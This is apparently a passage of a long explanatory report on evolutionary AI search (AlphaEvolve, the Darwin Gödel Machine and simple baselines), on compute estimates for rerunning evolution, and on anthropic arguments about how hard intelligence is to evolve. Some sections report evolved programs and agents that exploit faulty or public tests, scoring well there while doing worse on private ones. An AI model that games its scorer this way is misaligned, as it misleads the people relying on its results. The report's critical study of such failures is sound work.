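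*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) is about the theoretical limit on the speed of multiplying very large matrices. The number of steps grows as a power of the matrix's size, and mathematicians have been lowering the best known power since Strassen. Here AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that calculates a bound on this power. To rule out rounding errors, the researchers recalculated the result with exact fractions. They were still preparing to release the code for this check when they published, so the check was not independent.

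Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year published in May, mentions the Ramsey bounds only briefly and gives more space to industrial uses. It reports 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, a rise from 14% to over 88% in how often a neural network found workable settings for a power grid, and delivery routes 10.4% more efficient than a logistics company's previous ones. Some named customers vouch for their results, but the account cites no independent tests. The account is also partly an advertisement for a product that Google had been offering to selected cloud customers since December 2025. According to a later update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), AlphaEvolve became generally available in July 2026.

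### Agents that evolve their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code, whereas AlphaEvolve improves programs that solve other problems. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead requires only that a new version do well on a set of programming tasks. Jeff Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms, was a senior member of the team.

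The system evolves a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. At each step the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high test scores and few offspring. This agent reads the records of its attempts at the test, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

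The agents' prompts, tools and working methods change. For example, later agents could view part of a file instead of all of it, and could make several attempts at a task and ask a model to pick the best. The language model, the archive's rules, the way of choosing parents and the test stay the same.

After 80 steps, the success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored nearly as high on Polyglot, at 28.9%, so it had not just adapted to one test. It also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

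Choosing the best of many agents by their scores on a small test tends to overstate the chosen agent's ability. In the Polyglot experiment, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the improvement was about 16 points on the full benchmark, compared with about 24 on the search tasks.

SWE-bench has also lost credibility. Zhang and colleagues already thought that language models had probably been trained on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. These flaws make the final score of 50% hard to interpret. They cast less doubt on the improvement, because the first agent used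 the same model and could have drawn on the same memorised answers. But better tools might make memorised answers easier to use, and selection on faulty tests can favour agents that produce whatever those tests accept. The gain on Polyglot, which is less likely to be in the training data, is therefore better evidence.

Several successors try to remove limits of the original design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how promising its descendants are as a group. This could protect an agent that scores poorly but has excellent offspring, much as novelty search can protect a stepping stone. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, instead of between rounds of testing. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents share their experience. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, which can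 also change their procedure for making changes, and reports gains beyond programming.

The original took about two weeks for one run on SWE-bench. It matched the best human-designed agent that was publicly available and independently verified, but not the best private ones. Its developers imagined later versions that also retrain the language model. Evolution would then change the part that supplies most of the ability, but each candidate would require far more computation.

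### Does the evolutionary loop matter?

Zhang and colleagues tested what the loop contributes by removing parts of it. When they removed self-improvement, so that the first agent made all the changes, progress was good at first but soon tapered off. The loop also did worse when they removed the archive, so that each new agent came from the latest one that could still edit code. However, this version had to build on the latest agent even when that agent scored badly, while a plain hill climber would have gone back to the better one. The experiment shows that it helps to be able to return to earlier agents, but not that a large, varied archive is necessary.

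Novikov and colleagues ran a similar test on AlphaEvolve. In the version they called "No evolution", the language model received the same starting program every time. This version did clearly worse than the full system on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers with the same amount of computing. The result shows that building on earlier results helps, but not that the choice of parents matters, because the simplified version never used an earlier result.

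Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested the cases in between by comparing ShinkaEvolve, an openly available system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. Repeated sampling generates many separate programs with the model and keeps the best. Sequential sampling produces a batch of programs and then shows the model a random selection of those that ran. Both methods use the programs' scores only to pick a final winner, not to choose parents.

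On nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with $20 to spend on each, repeated sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four and sequential sampling on six. These are four of the nine:

| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
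| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so its results are not directly comparable. Even so, the gap on the kissing number is a reason not to conclude that simple methods are always enough. A simple method that does well for $20 might stop improving where a longer evolutionary search would continue to improve. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets, and cite a 2026 study of automated proof search in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of the differences may be due to luck.

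The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming problems when each method could generate 50 programs. Sequential sampling also beat a specialised evolutionary system in six of ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit. Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, so the researchers are less likely to have been trying to make it look bad.

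Human choices about the problem mattered more than the search method. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve a prompt full of expert hints about packing circles, it reached its published result in all three runs, but in only one of three when the prompt was plain. For the uncertainty inequality, every search method lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. Restating the problem improved the bound about 20 times as much as searching had.

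*CodeEvolve* (2025) is evidence that the details of the loop can matter. With matched settings and budgets, its system did better than two other evolutionary systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems. This result does not show that CodeEvolve would do better than a simple loop.

### What happens during a run

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines how four evolutionary systems reached their final scores, using records of 121 runs of 100 steps each on mathematical and programming problems. The line of descent from the starting program to the best final program was typically only six generations long in mathematics and four in programming, so most steps went into branches that did not lead to the best program.

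In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the language model added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier, often only about five steps before. This repetition happened with every system and language model, and became more common as runs went on. The models could write sensible code but apparently had little memory of what the search had already tried.

Much of the later progress came from adjusting numbers in a program whose structure was already in place. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numbers with Bayesian optimization, a standard method for finding good settings in few trials. With 24 trials, 13 of 15 programs matched or beat the best score of the whole run. One run had ended at 0.521, and tuning a program from the middle of it gave 0.886. In these cases, the evolutionary system was using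 an expensive language model for work that an ordinary tuning program could do.

The changes most likely to raise a score were different from the most common ones. Changes to a program's basic structure had about 1.5 times the usual odds of helping, and calls to outside software libraries had about 3.6 times the usual odds. The figure for libraries is less reliable because the language model that sorted the changes often disagreed with people about this category. If that figure holds up, bringing in code that people have already written is one of the best mutations available to these systems.

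Pelleriti and colleagues also took the prompts from 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score, and gave each one to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered about 76% of the original score. This suggests that a breakthrough was partly luck, but that much of its value came from what the run had already collected in the prompt.

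### Two readings of the success

These systems are one reason to think that evolution has become a productive part of AI research. AlphaEvolve has improved methods that mathematicians worked on for decades, and it has shortened the training of the models it uses. It reached the 48-multiplication method through 15 successive mutations, the kind of accumulation that evolution is good at, and a model that always started from the original program did not do as well.

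On another reading, the language model is the designer and the loop gives it more attempts. The model learned from human work, so it can propose changes that a random mutation would almost never produce. One of the mutations in the matrix program replaced Adam, a common training rule, with its successor AdamW, which people had published years before. AutoML-Zero had to try about 10 trillion random programs to recover techniques of similar difficulty, while a language model can write one down directly.

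Comparing FunSearch with AlphaEvolve supports the view that the language model contributes more to the results than selection does. AlphaEvolve used better models and fuller prompts, and it needed thousands of samples rather than millions, even though its programs were much longer. It also did worse when the researchers restricted it to a small model. If selection contributed more, using a weaker model would matter less.

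Genomes have evolved so that a mutation often produces a working body. A supporter of the evolutionary route could therefore answer that variation in nature is not entirely blind in its effects either. Zhang and colleagues want to copy this growing capacity to evolve. The example of genomes is a good reason to study how a search might improve its own mutations, but language models did not acquire their ability to produce useful variations by evolving.

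Both readings can be true, because they answer different questions. Letting a model build on its own earlier attempts and test each one does help AI research, although a loop much simpler than AlphaEvolve's is often enough. But AlphaEvolve's success is almost no evidence that blind mutation and selection could produce a similar system from nothing.

### Why the scorer sets the limit

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic scorer. The loop works because it can reject thousands of bad ideas without human review. Judging 5,000 candidates at an hour each would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. Many experiments in biology or chemistry are hard to automate.

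Slow scoring is a lesser problem, because a company with enough hardware can test many candidates at once. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing time to test one candidate. But when one mutation builds on another, the first has to be scored before the second can be tried. The program in the study of very large matrices took about five hours to run, so a chain of 15 successive improvements would take at least three days even with unlimited hardware.

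Noise is more serious, because a search can select designs that scored well by luck. Gideoni and colleagues examined systems that evolve ways of using a language model to answer questions from a mathematics competition. The winning designs did well in the tests used to choose them but lost more than ten points on new questions, and a simple majority vote among several answers did better. The new questions were probably harder, but the majority vote lost only about five points. The researchers estimate that reducing the random error in a score to half a percentage point would require more than 60 attempts at each question and cost over 20 times as much as the usual procedure.

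A precise score can still measure the wrong thing, as earlier experiments with deleted files and falling towers showed. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored evolved programs on private tests that the search had never used. For two of the four systems, the supposed improvements lowered private test performance on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's program improved on the public test but lost 1,610 rating points on the private one, where OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606.

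A language model can judge the candidates when there is no exact scorer. AlphaEvolve can already do this for qualities such as simplicity, but its developers have not optimized it for the purpose. However, the judge can make the same mistakes as the model that writes the programs. A program's output gives an independent check on a mathematical construction, but there is no equivalent check for an essay or a scientific theory.

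People therefore still do much of the work before the loop starts. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says that most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used the system, describes them spending many months discovering hidden constraints and finding a scoring method that led to valid solutions. The experts often learned what they wanted only after seeing the results of their first scoring method.

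Self-improving agents need an even better scorer, because any fault in it affects every later generation. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent better at fixing software is also better at improving itself. This is reasonable for agents made of code, but fixing software is only a small part of what people mean by intelligence. Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks together with the agents, as POET does with its obstacle courses. A program can check whether a simulated walker has crossed a gap, but nobody has written a comparable test for understanding.

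## How much computation a rerun of evolution would take

A computer that repeated the evolution of human intelligence would have to test an enormous number of creatures, and simulating their brains would probably take a large share of the computation. Researchers measure the total computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A computer's speed is the number of FLOP it can do each second, written FLOP/s, so a machine that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s for 100 seconds does 10^18 FLOP.

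### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons, because testing a candidate for intelligence probably means simulating how its brain develops, learns and thinks. This lets them ignore the world's roughly 10^30 bacteria and similar cells, and start the count less than a billion years ago, when nervous systems appeared. Eric Baum has argued that evolution did some of the useful work before then, because the way genomes are organised helps it search.

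There are about 10^19 insects. Shulman and Bostrom give each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, since many small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to cover all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^11 neurons each.

The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the model includes. To fit a billion years into a one-year run, the computer also has to work a billion times faster than life did. The speed it needs is therefore 10^25 neurons × the cost per neuron × 10^9:

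| Model | FLOP/s per neuron at life's own pace | Speed needed for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP/s |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOP/s |
| Neuron with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10^40 FLOP/s |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 1.2 × 10^43 to 1.2 × 10^44 FLOP/s |

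Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be 10^34. At 10^31 FLOP/s, each neuron would get one operation every thousand seconds, far less than their least demanding model requires.

The correction strengthens their conclusion. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer was Japan's K computer, which ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that rate would multiply speed by about 10^15, to roughly 10^31 FLOP/s. That almost reaches the printed lower figure but is only a thousandth of the corrected one.

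To finish in one year, a rerun would also have to simulate each year of a creature's life in about 30 milliseconds, so total computing power alone would not be enough. Extra machines can simulate more creatures at once, but they can't start a generation before its parents exist.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when it would become affordable to train "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She did not know how much computation this would take, so she made several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. The largest, the evolution anchor, is the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes her calculation:

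1. Neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
2. Most animals in that time were tiny, so take the nematode, a small worm, as typical. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at any moment.
3. If each nematode's nervous system does about 10^4 FLOP/s, all of them together do 10^25 FLOP/s.
4. Over the whole period, that makes 10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

At 10^15 FLOP/s per human brain, today's 7 billion people would add about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the nematodes, but there were far fewer people for most of history. The per-brain figure is uncertain. A report on brain computation from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for one of its main methods.

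Cotra's figure is a total and Shulman and Bostrom's is a speed, so comparing them requires a conversion. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so doing 10^41 FLOP in a year takes about 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s, or about a third of the corrected lower figure of 10^34. The remaining difference arises because the two calculations use different roundings of the length of evolutionary history.

This agreement is partly luck. The best-studied nematode has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's estimate works out to roughly 30 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, simulating the insects and other animals that Shulman and Bostrom count would take about 30 times her total. With their most detailed model of a neuron, a one-year run would take about 4 × 10^51 FLOP.

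### The cost of a world

Neurons respond to what happens around them, so a simulation of evolution also needs an environment. Sempere thinks Cotra's estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate it. He compares this to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, whose developers had to simulate the board as well as the player.

He gives two examples of how much computation simulating a world might take. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while a £1.2 billion computer for weather forecasting runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Running them for 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^32 FLOP respectively. Both are negligible next to 10^41, but a weather model is far too coarse to represent something as small as a worm's food, and one copy of Minecraft could not hold every animal on Earth.

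The result depends on how many such worlds the simulation needs. A computer able to run Minecraft for every 10-metre square of Earth's surface would add 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP/s, only a quarter of the computation for the neurons. One for every nematode would raise the total for the whole rerun to 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times Cotra's figure.

Jennifer Lin's *A Review of the Bio Anchors Report* (2022) raises a similar objection. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a rerun would need a complex environment and simulated bodies to connect the brains to it. Lin did not expect the technology to be an obstacle, but thought the environment could take up a significant share of the computation, though she gave no figure.

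The blogger Meanderingmoose goes much further in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, arguing that a true upper bound has to include molecules because evolution acts on DNA. Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the calculation as 10^10 people × 10^28 atoms each × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds. At one FLOP per atom per second, this makes 10^60 FLOP. The original gives 10^70, which they take to be a typo. They think one FLOP is probably far too little, because atoms affect one another, and they find the factor of 10^6 arbitrary. On the other hand, most of those atoms had no influence on how intelligence evolved.

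Shulman and Bostrom reply to this kind of objection that the best world for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the one that imitates nature most closely. AI programs already learn in abstract worlds, such as simple games and mathematical proofs. A programmer could avoid simulating a world by using robots in the real one, but robots can't operate faster than real time, so evolving intelligence this way might take millions of years.

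Cotra also expected running the model to take more computation than simulating its environment. She pointed out that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games do, and that supplying text takes almost none. Language models have since learned a great deal from text. But a rerun of evolution would begin without any human writing, and the simulated animals of the past 30 years stayed simple partly because their worlds were empty. Simple environments may be enough, but nobody has yet evolved anything close to general intelligence in one.

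Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest adequate world and gave up. They also noticed a deeper problem, which is that Cotra's anchor is supposed to rest on what evolution actually did, and researchers who simplify the planet to whatever might be enough are guessing again.

### An estimate from sunlight

The researcher Ege Erdil avoided counting animals altogether. He treated Earth as a computer powered by the sun and asked how much computation its energy could support. Ahuja and Schmidt set out his steps:

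1. Earth receives and radiates about 4 × 10^24 joules a year.
2. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses a minimum amount of energy, which rises with temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero it is about 3 × 10^-23 joules, enough for about 10^47 erasures a year.
3. Earth's surface is about a hundred times warmer than that, so divide by 10^2.
4. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, so divide by 10^2 to 10^3.
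5. Real physical systems use far more than the minimum energy, so divide by 10^4 to 10^5.
6. Most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution, so divide by 10^2 to 10^3.

This leaves between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year, or 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP over a billion years. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, which gives a total of 10^45.

Sunlight is easier to measure than the number of worms, but the other steps in the estimate are rough guesses. The method also gives an upper limit only for the computation evolution itself could have done. Simulating a process can use more energy than the process itself, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, so a rerun could take more than 10^45 FLOP.

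To tighten the estimate, the draft assumes that Earth turned energy into computation no more efficiently than a human brain or body does. It arrives at upper limits of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. The method as described suggests a much higher limit. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, so a billion years of sunlight would give 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Even if only a thousandth of that energy counted, the limit would be 2 × 10^44 FLOP. The draft is therefore a weak reason to lower the anchor.

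### The savings nobody can estimate

All these figures rest on the assumption that a programmer would copy evolution's inefficiencies. As far as Shulman and Bostrom knew, a more efficient search might reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵.

Savings of that size would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16. The K computer could perform 10^16 FLOP in one second. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would also more than offset the 19 that molecular simulation adds. Erdil's allowance for the chance that Earth was lucky adds at most six. The size of the savings affects the estimate more than any other number does, and there is almost no evidence about it.

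Smaller populations are one possible saving. Cotra noted that the number of animals in nature depends on how many a habitat can support, and is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives three smaller reruns:

| Rerun | Generations | Population | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent human history | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^31 to 10^35 FLOP |
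| The whole evolution of *Homo sapiens* | 100,000 | 1 million | 10^35 to 10^39 FLOP |
| Mammals | 1 million | 1 billion | 10^39 to 10^43 FLOP |

The range in each row is based on 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP per individual. The lower figure is about what a human brain does in 30 years at 10^15 FLOP/s. The rerun that needs the least computation starts from creatures that are already nearly human, but anyone who could program those would have solved most of the problem. Hannun writes that, in general, the less a programmer builds in at the start, the more computation the search needs. He suggests starting with the equivalent of early many-celled life, when DNA and the machinery for reading it already existed.

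No amount of computation will be enough if the programmer's encoding leaves out the right kind of brain. Lin argues that evolution explored kinds of brain that nobody knows how to describe to a computer. A commenter on her review thought she put the chance that something like this was missing at about 50%, compared with 10% for Cotra and at most 5% for himself. Lin agreed that they were relying on different intuitions, and added that people who think a lot is missing may have no reason to care about Cotra's calculation.

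### Compared with present training runs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI, which released the model in 2023, has not published a figure. By Cotra's estimate, the world's nematodes together perform as much computation as that training run in about two seconds.

The computation available for the largest training runs has recently grown about 3.6 times a year, according to Epoch figures in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander. If growth continued at that rate from GPT-4 onwards, a training run would reach each estimate after the following number of years:

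| Estimate | Total computation | Years after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 FLOP | 28 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected lower figure for one year | 3 × 10^41 FLOP | 29 |
| Erdil's estimate from sunlight | 10^45 FLOP | 35 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, upper figure for one year | 4 × 10^51 FLOP | 47 |
| Molecular simulation | 10^60 FLOP | 62 |

This projection reaches Cotra's figure in about 2051. Starting from a run ten times as large as GPT-4's would bring the date forward by less than two years. The date depends far more on the growth rate. If growth slowed to tenfold every 6.7 years, the rate Shulman and Bostrom saw in ordinary computers, Cotra's figure would be about 105 years away.

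Growth of 3.6 times a year is very unlikely to last for decades. Part of it comes from companies' spending on AI, which cannot keep growing faster than the whole economy. Another part comes from longer training runs, which companies can't keep extending without delaying their products. *GATE*, an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025, also includes limits on energy and on the heat that large-scale computing would release.

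The energy limit alone may rule out a one-year rerun. At room temperature, Landauer's principle requires at least 3 × 10^-21 joules to erase a bit. With 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP, 10^41 FLOP would need at least 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 joules, about 50 to 500 times the roughly 6 × 10^20 joules the world uses in a year. Conventional computers would need this much even if they were physically perfect. Today's AI chips do about 10^12 FLOP per joule and would need about 25,000 years' worth of the energy Earth receives from the sun. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory escape Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a practical one on this scale.

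Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a given model, so forecasters also measure "effective compute", which is computation multiplied by how efficiently programmers use it. By Epoch's figures, effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, and at that rate it would reach 10^41 about 15 years after GPT-4. But most of the algorithmic improvements are for networks trained by gradient descent, and they wouldn't necessarily reduce the computation needed to simulate a worm or the soil it lives in.

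### What became of the forecast

Cotra originally put her median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to about 2040. Alexander thinks the original date is no longer plausible, although most of her method has held up. Spending and the price of computation followed her forecasts fairly closely.

The main mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms improve. Cotra relied mostly on a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a fixed task halved every 16 months, and she assumed somewhat slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks. Alexander cites a 2025 review by John Crox of Tom Davidson's updated version of the model. Crox found that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, instead of 1.3 times. Replacing the old figures with Epoch's moved Davidson's date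 for general AI from 2043 to 2030.

This correction fits recent progress, but it doesn't yet confirm the model, because nobody can check a forecast for 2030 in 2026.

The evolution anchor had little to do with the mistake. Cotra gave it only 10% of the weight in her forecast, and Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, suggested 3% because evolution is such an inefficient way to search. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them and keeping only the most plausible one, based on a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's own calculation gives 10^41.)

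The anchor mattered more to people who doubted that existing methods would ever produce general intelligence, because it seemed that a computation as large as evolution's should succeed even if every cleverer idea failed. Sempere found this argument persuasive until he noticed that it left out the environment. Even then, he suggested only small changes to most people's forecasts. Cotra expected some machine-learning researchers to argue that evolution's computation would not be enough, but she disagreed with them.

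Engineers have since trained very capable systems with roughly a million-billionth of the computation in Cotra's anchor of 10^41 FLOP. Those systems learned from human writing, so they don't show that Cotra overestimated how much computation evolution performed. But they do make the anchor much less useful for forecasting. If present methods lead to human-level AI, nobody will need that much computation. If they stall, a rerun of evolution is a poor fallback for this century unless someone finds most of the efficiency gains it still needs.

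## What Earth's history says about how hard intelligence is to evolve

If intelligence evolved on Earth through unusual luck, rerunning evolution might take far more computation than Earth's animals performed. Both forms of the evolutionary argument assume that intelligence was not hard to evolve and did not depend on such luck.

The existence of people may not support that assumption, even though it seems to. In the slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Carl Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. Evolution produced both on Earth, but that doesn't show that they are about equally difficult, as an engineer might suppose. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, whereas we could never find ourselves on a planet without intelligent life, however hard intelligence is to evolve.

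Every civilisation finds that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, even in Shulman and Bostrom's scenario where this happens on only one planet in 10^1000. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers only find themselves in places that produced observers. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) warned biologists that they could misread the evolutionary record if they ignored such effects.

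### A coin toss with ten or a thousand people

Philosophers disagree about what people should conclude from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading rules for such reasoning using a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Suppose you are one of these people, know the set-up, and then see that your room number is 10 or lower. What is the probability that the coin landed heads?

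Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. Suppose the class is everyone God creates. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Heads would put everyone in the first ten rooms, while tails would put only 1% of people there. Once you see that your room is one of the first ten, heads is 100 times as likely as tails, so its probability is 100/101.

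Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence also favours theories on which more observers exist. You multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of people who would be in your situation. Before you see your room number, that number is a thousand for tails and ten for heads, so tails is 100 times as likely. After you see it, the number is ten for both, so heads and tails are equally likely.

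| Rule | Probability of heads before you see the room number | Probability of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

The reasoning about the coin also applies to how hard intelligence is to evolve. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that is common or rare. So under the SSA, the fact that we evolved is no evidence either way. Under the SIA, it nearly settles the question in favour of the easy scenario. Someone who began by thinking the easy and extreme scenarios equally likely would end up considering the easy one about 10^1000 times as likely. If other evidence favoured the extreme scenario by a factor of a trillion trillion, the easy one would still be about 10^976 times as likely.

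### What each rule costs

The SSA gives different answers for different reference classes, and there is no agreed way to choose one. If the class in the coin toss contains only people who know that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 50%. The SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument. If you number all humans in order of birth, finding that you have a fairly low number favours theories on which few people will ever live, just as a low room number favoured heads. Many people find it hard to believe that they can learn this about the future from the number of humans born before them.

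The SIA has a converse problem, which philosophers illustrate with the "presumptuous philosopher". He tells physicists not to bother with an experiment that would decide between two theories, because the one that implies far more observers must be true. Turchin (2020), in *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia*, applies the same reasoning to whether life can spread between stars. If it can, there may be a billion times as many civilisations, so we probably live in a universe where it can.

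Shulman and Bostrom point out that if you give any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, the SIA makes you certain that you live in one. It can also make you almost certain that you are in a computer simulation, since simulated people could vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. In his slides, Shulman says that the SIA requires "much counterintuitive bullet-biting".

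### The empty sky

Even under the SIA, there is a limit to how easily intelligence could evolve. The SIA favours hypotheses on which many observers, like us, live on a planet that took about 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation and see no sign of any other. If intelligence evolved quickly on most planets, an older civilisation might have settled on Earth before humans could appear.

In 2019 the researcher Lukas Finnveden used this limit to estimate how common civilisations are. He started with a very wide range of guesses about how often life starts, deliberately set low, and assumed that civilisations can travel between galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. The SIA raised his estimate to the point where any more civilisations would have made our empty galaxy too surprising. He found that, on average, other civilisations will already occupy 95% of the space that people could reach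 when people get there.

If this result is right, intelligence is common across the universe, but nearly every suitable planet could still fail to produce it. For a programmer, this rules out odds as low as one success in 10^1000 planets but does not guarantee success on the first simulated Earth. The estimate also depends on travel between galaxies being possible. If no civilisation can leave home, the absence of visible civilisations is no evidence that they are rare, and the SIA strongly favours this possibility. Finnveden set that possibility aside because he wanted to know how people should act, and people who cannot leave home have little influence on the distant future.

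He also offered a way to reach the same practical conclusions without the SIA. If many civilisations like ours face the same decision and reason in the same way, a choice made in one is made in all of them, so choices matter more if civilisations are common. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* later compared this decision-theoretic approach with the SSA and the SIA. The approach can guide someone who cares about the total effect of a choice, but it is of little use for forecasting AI, because a reason to act as if intelligence were easy to evolve is not evidence that it is.

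### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Someone who uses the SSA needs evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee. Intelligent observers must find that intelligence evolved once, among their own ancestors. They need not find that clever animals also evolved in other lineages. Biologists call the independent evolution of the same ability convergent evolution, and Shulman and Bostrom give these examples:

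| Animals | When their last common ancestor with humans lived | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, passing on ways of using them, deceiving thieves |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognising themselves in a mirror |

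Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Octopuses are the most striking case of intelligence evolving separately from ours, because our last common ancestor with them was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Relative to body size, octopuses have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles.

Octopuses and crows are evidence against some of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. Suppose you assign a 40% chance to intelligence not being hard to evolve, and 20% to each of three places where the extraordinary luck could lie: before the first nervous systems, between those and clever animals, and between clever animals and humans. If octopuses and crows rule out the second, the chance that intelligence was not hard to evolve rises from 40% to 50%. This increase is far smaller than the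 one the SIA provides.

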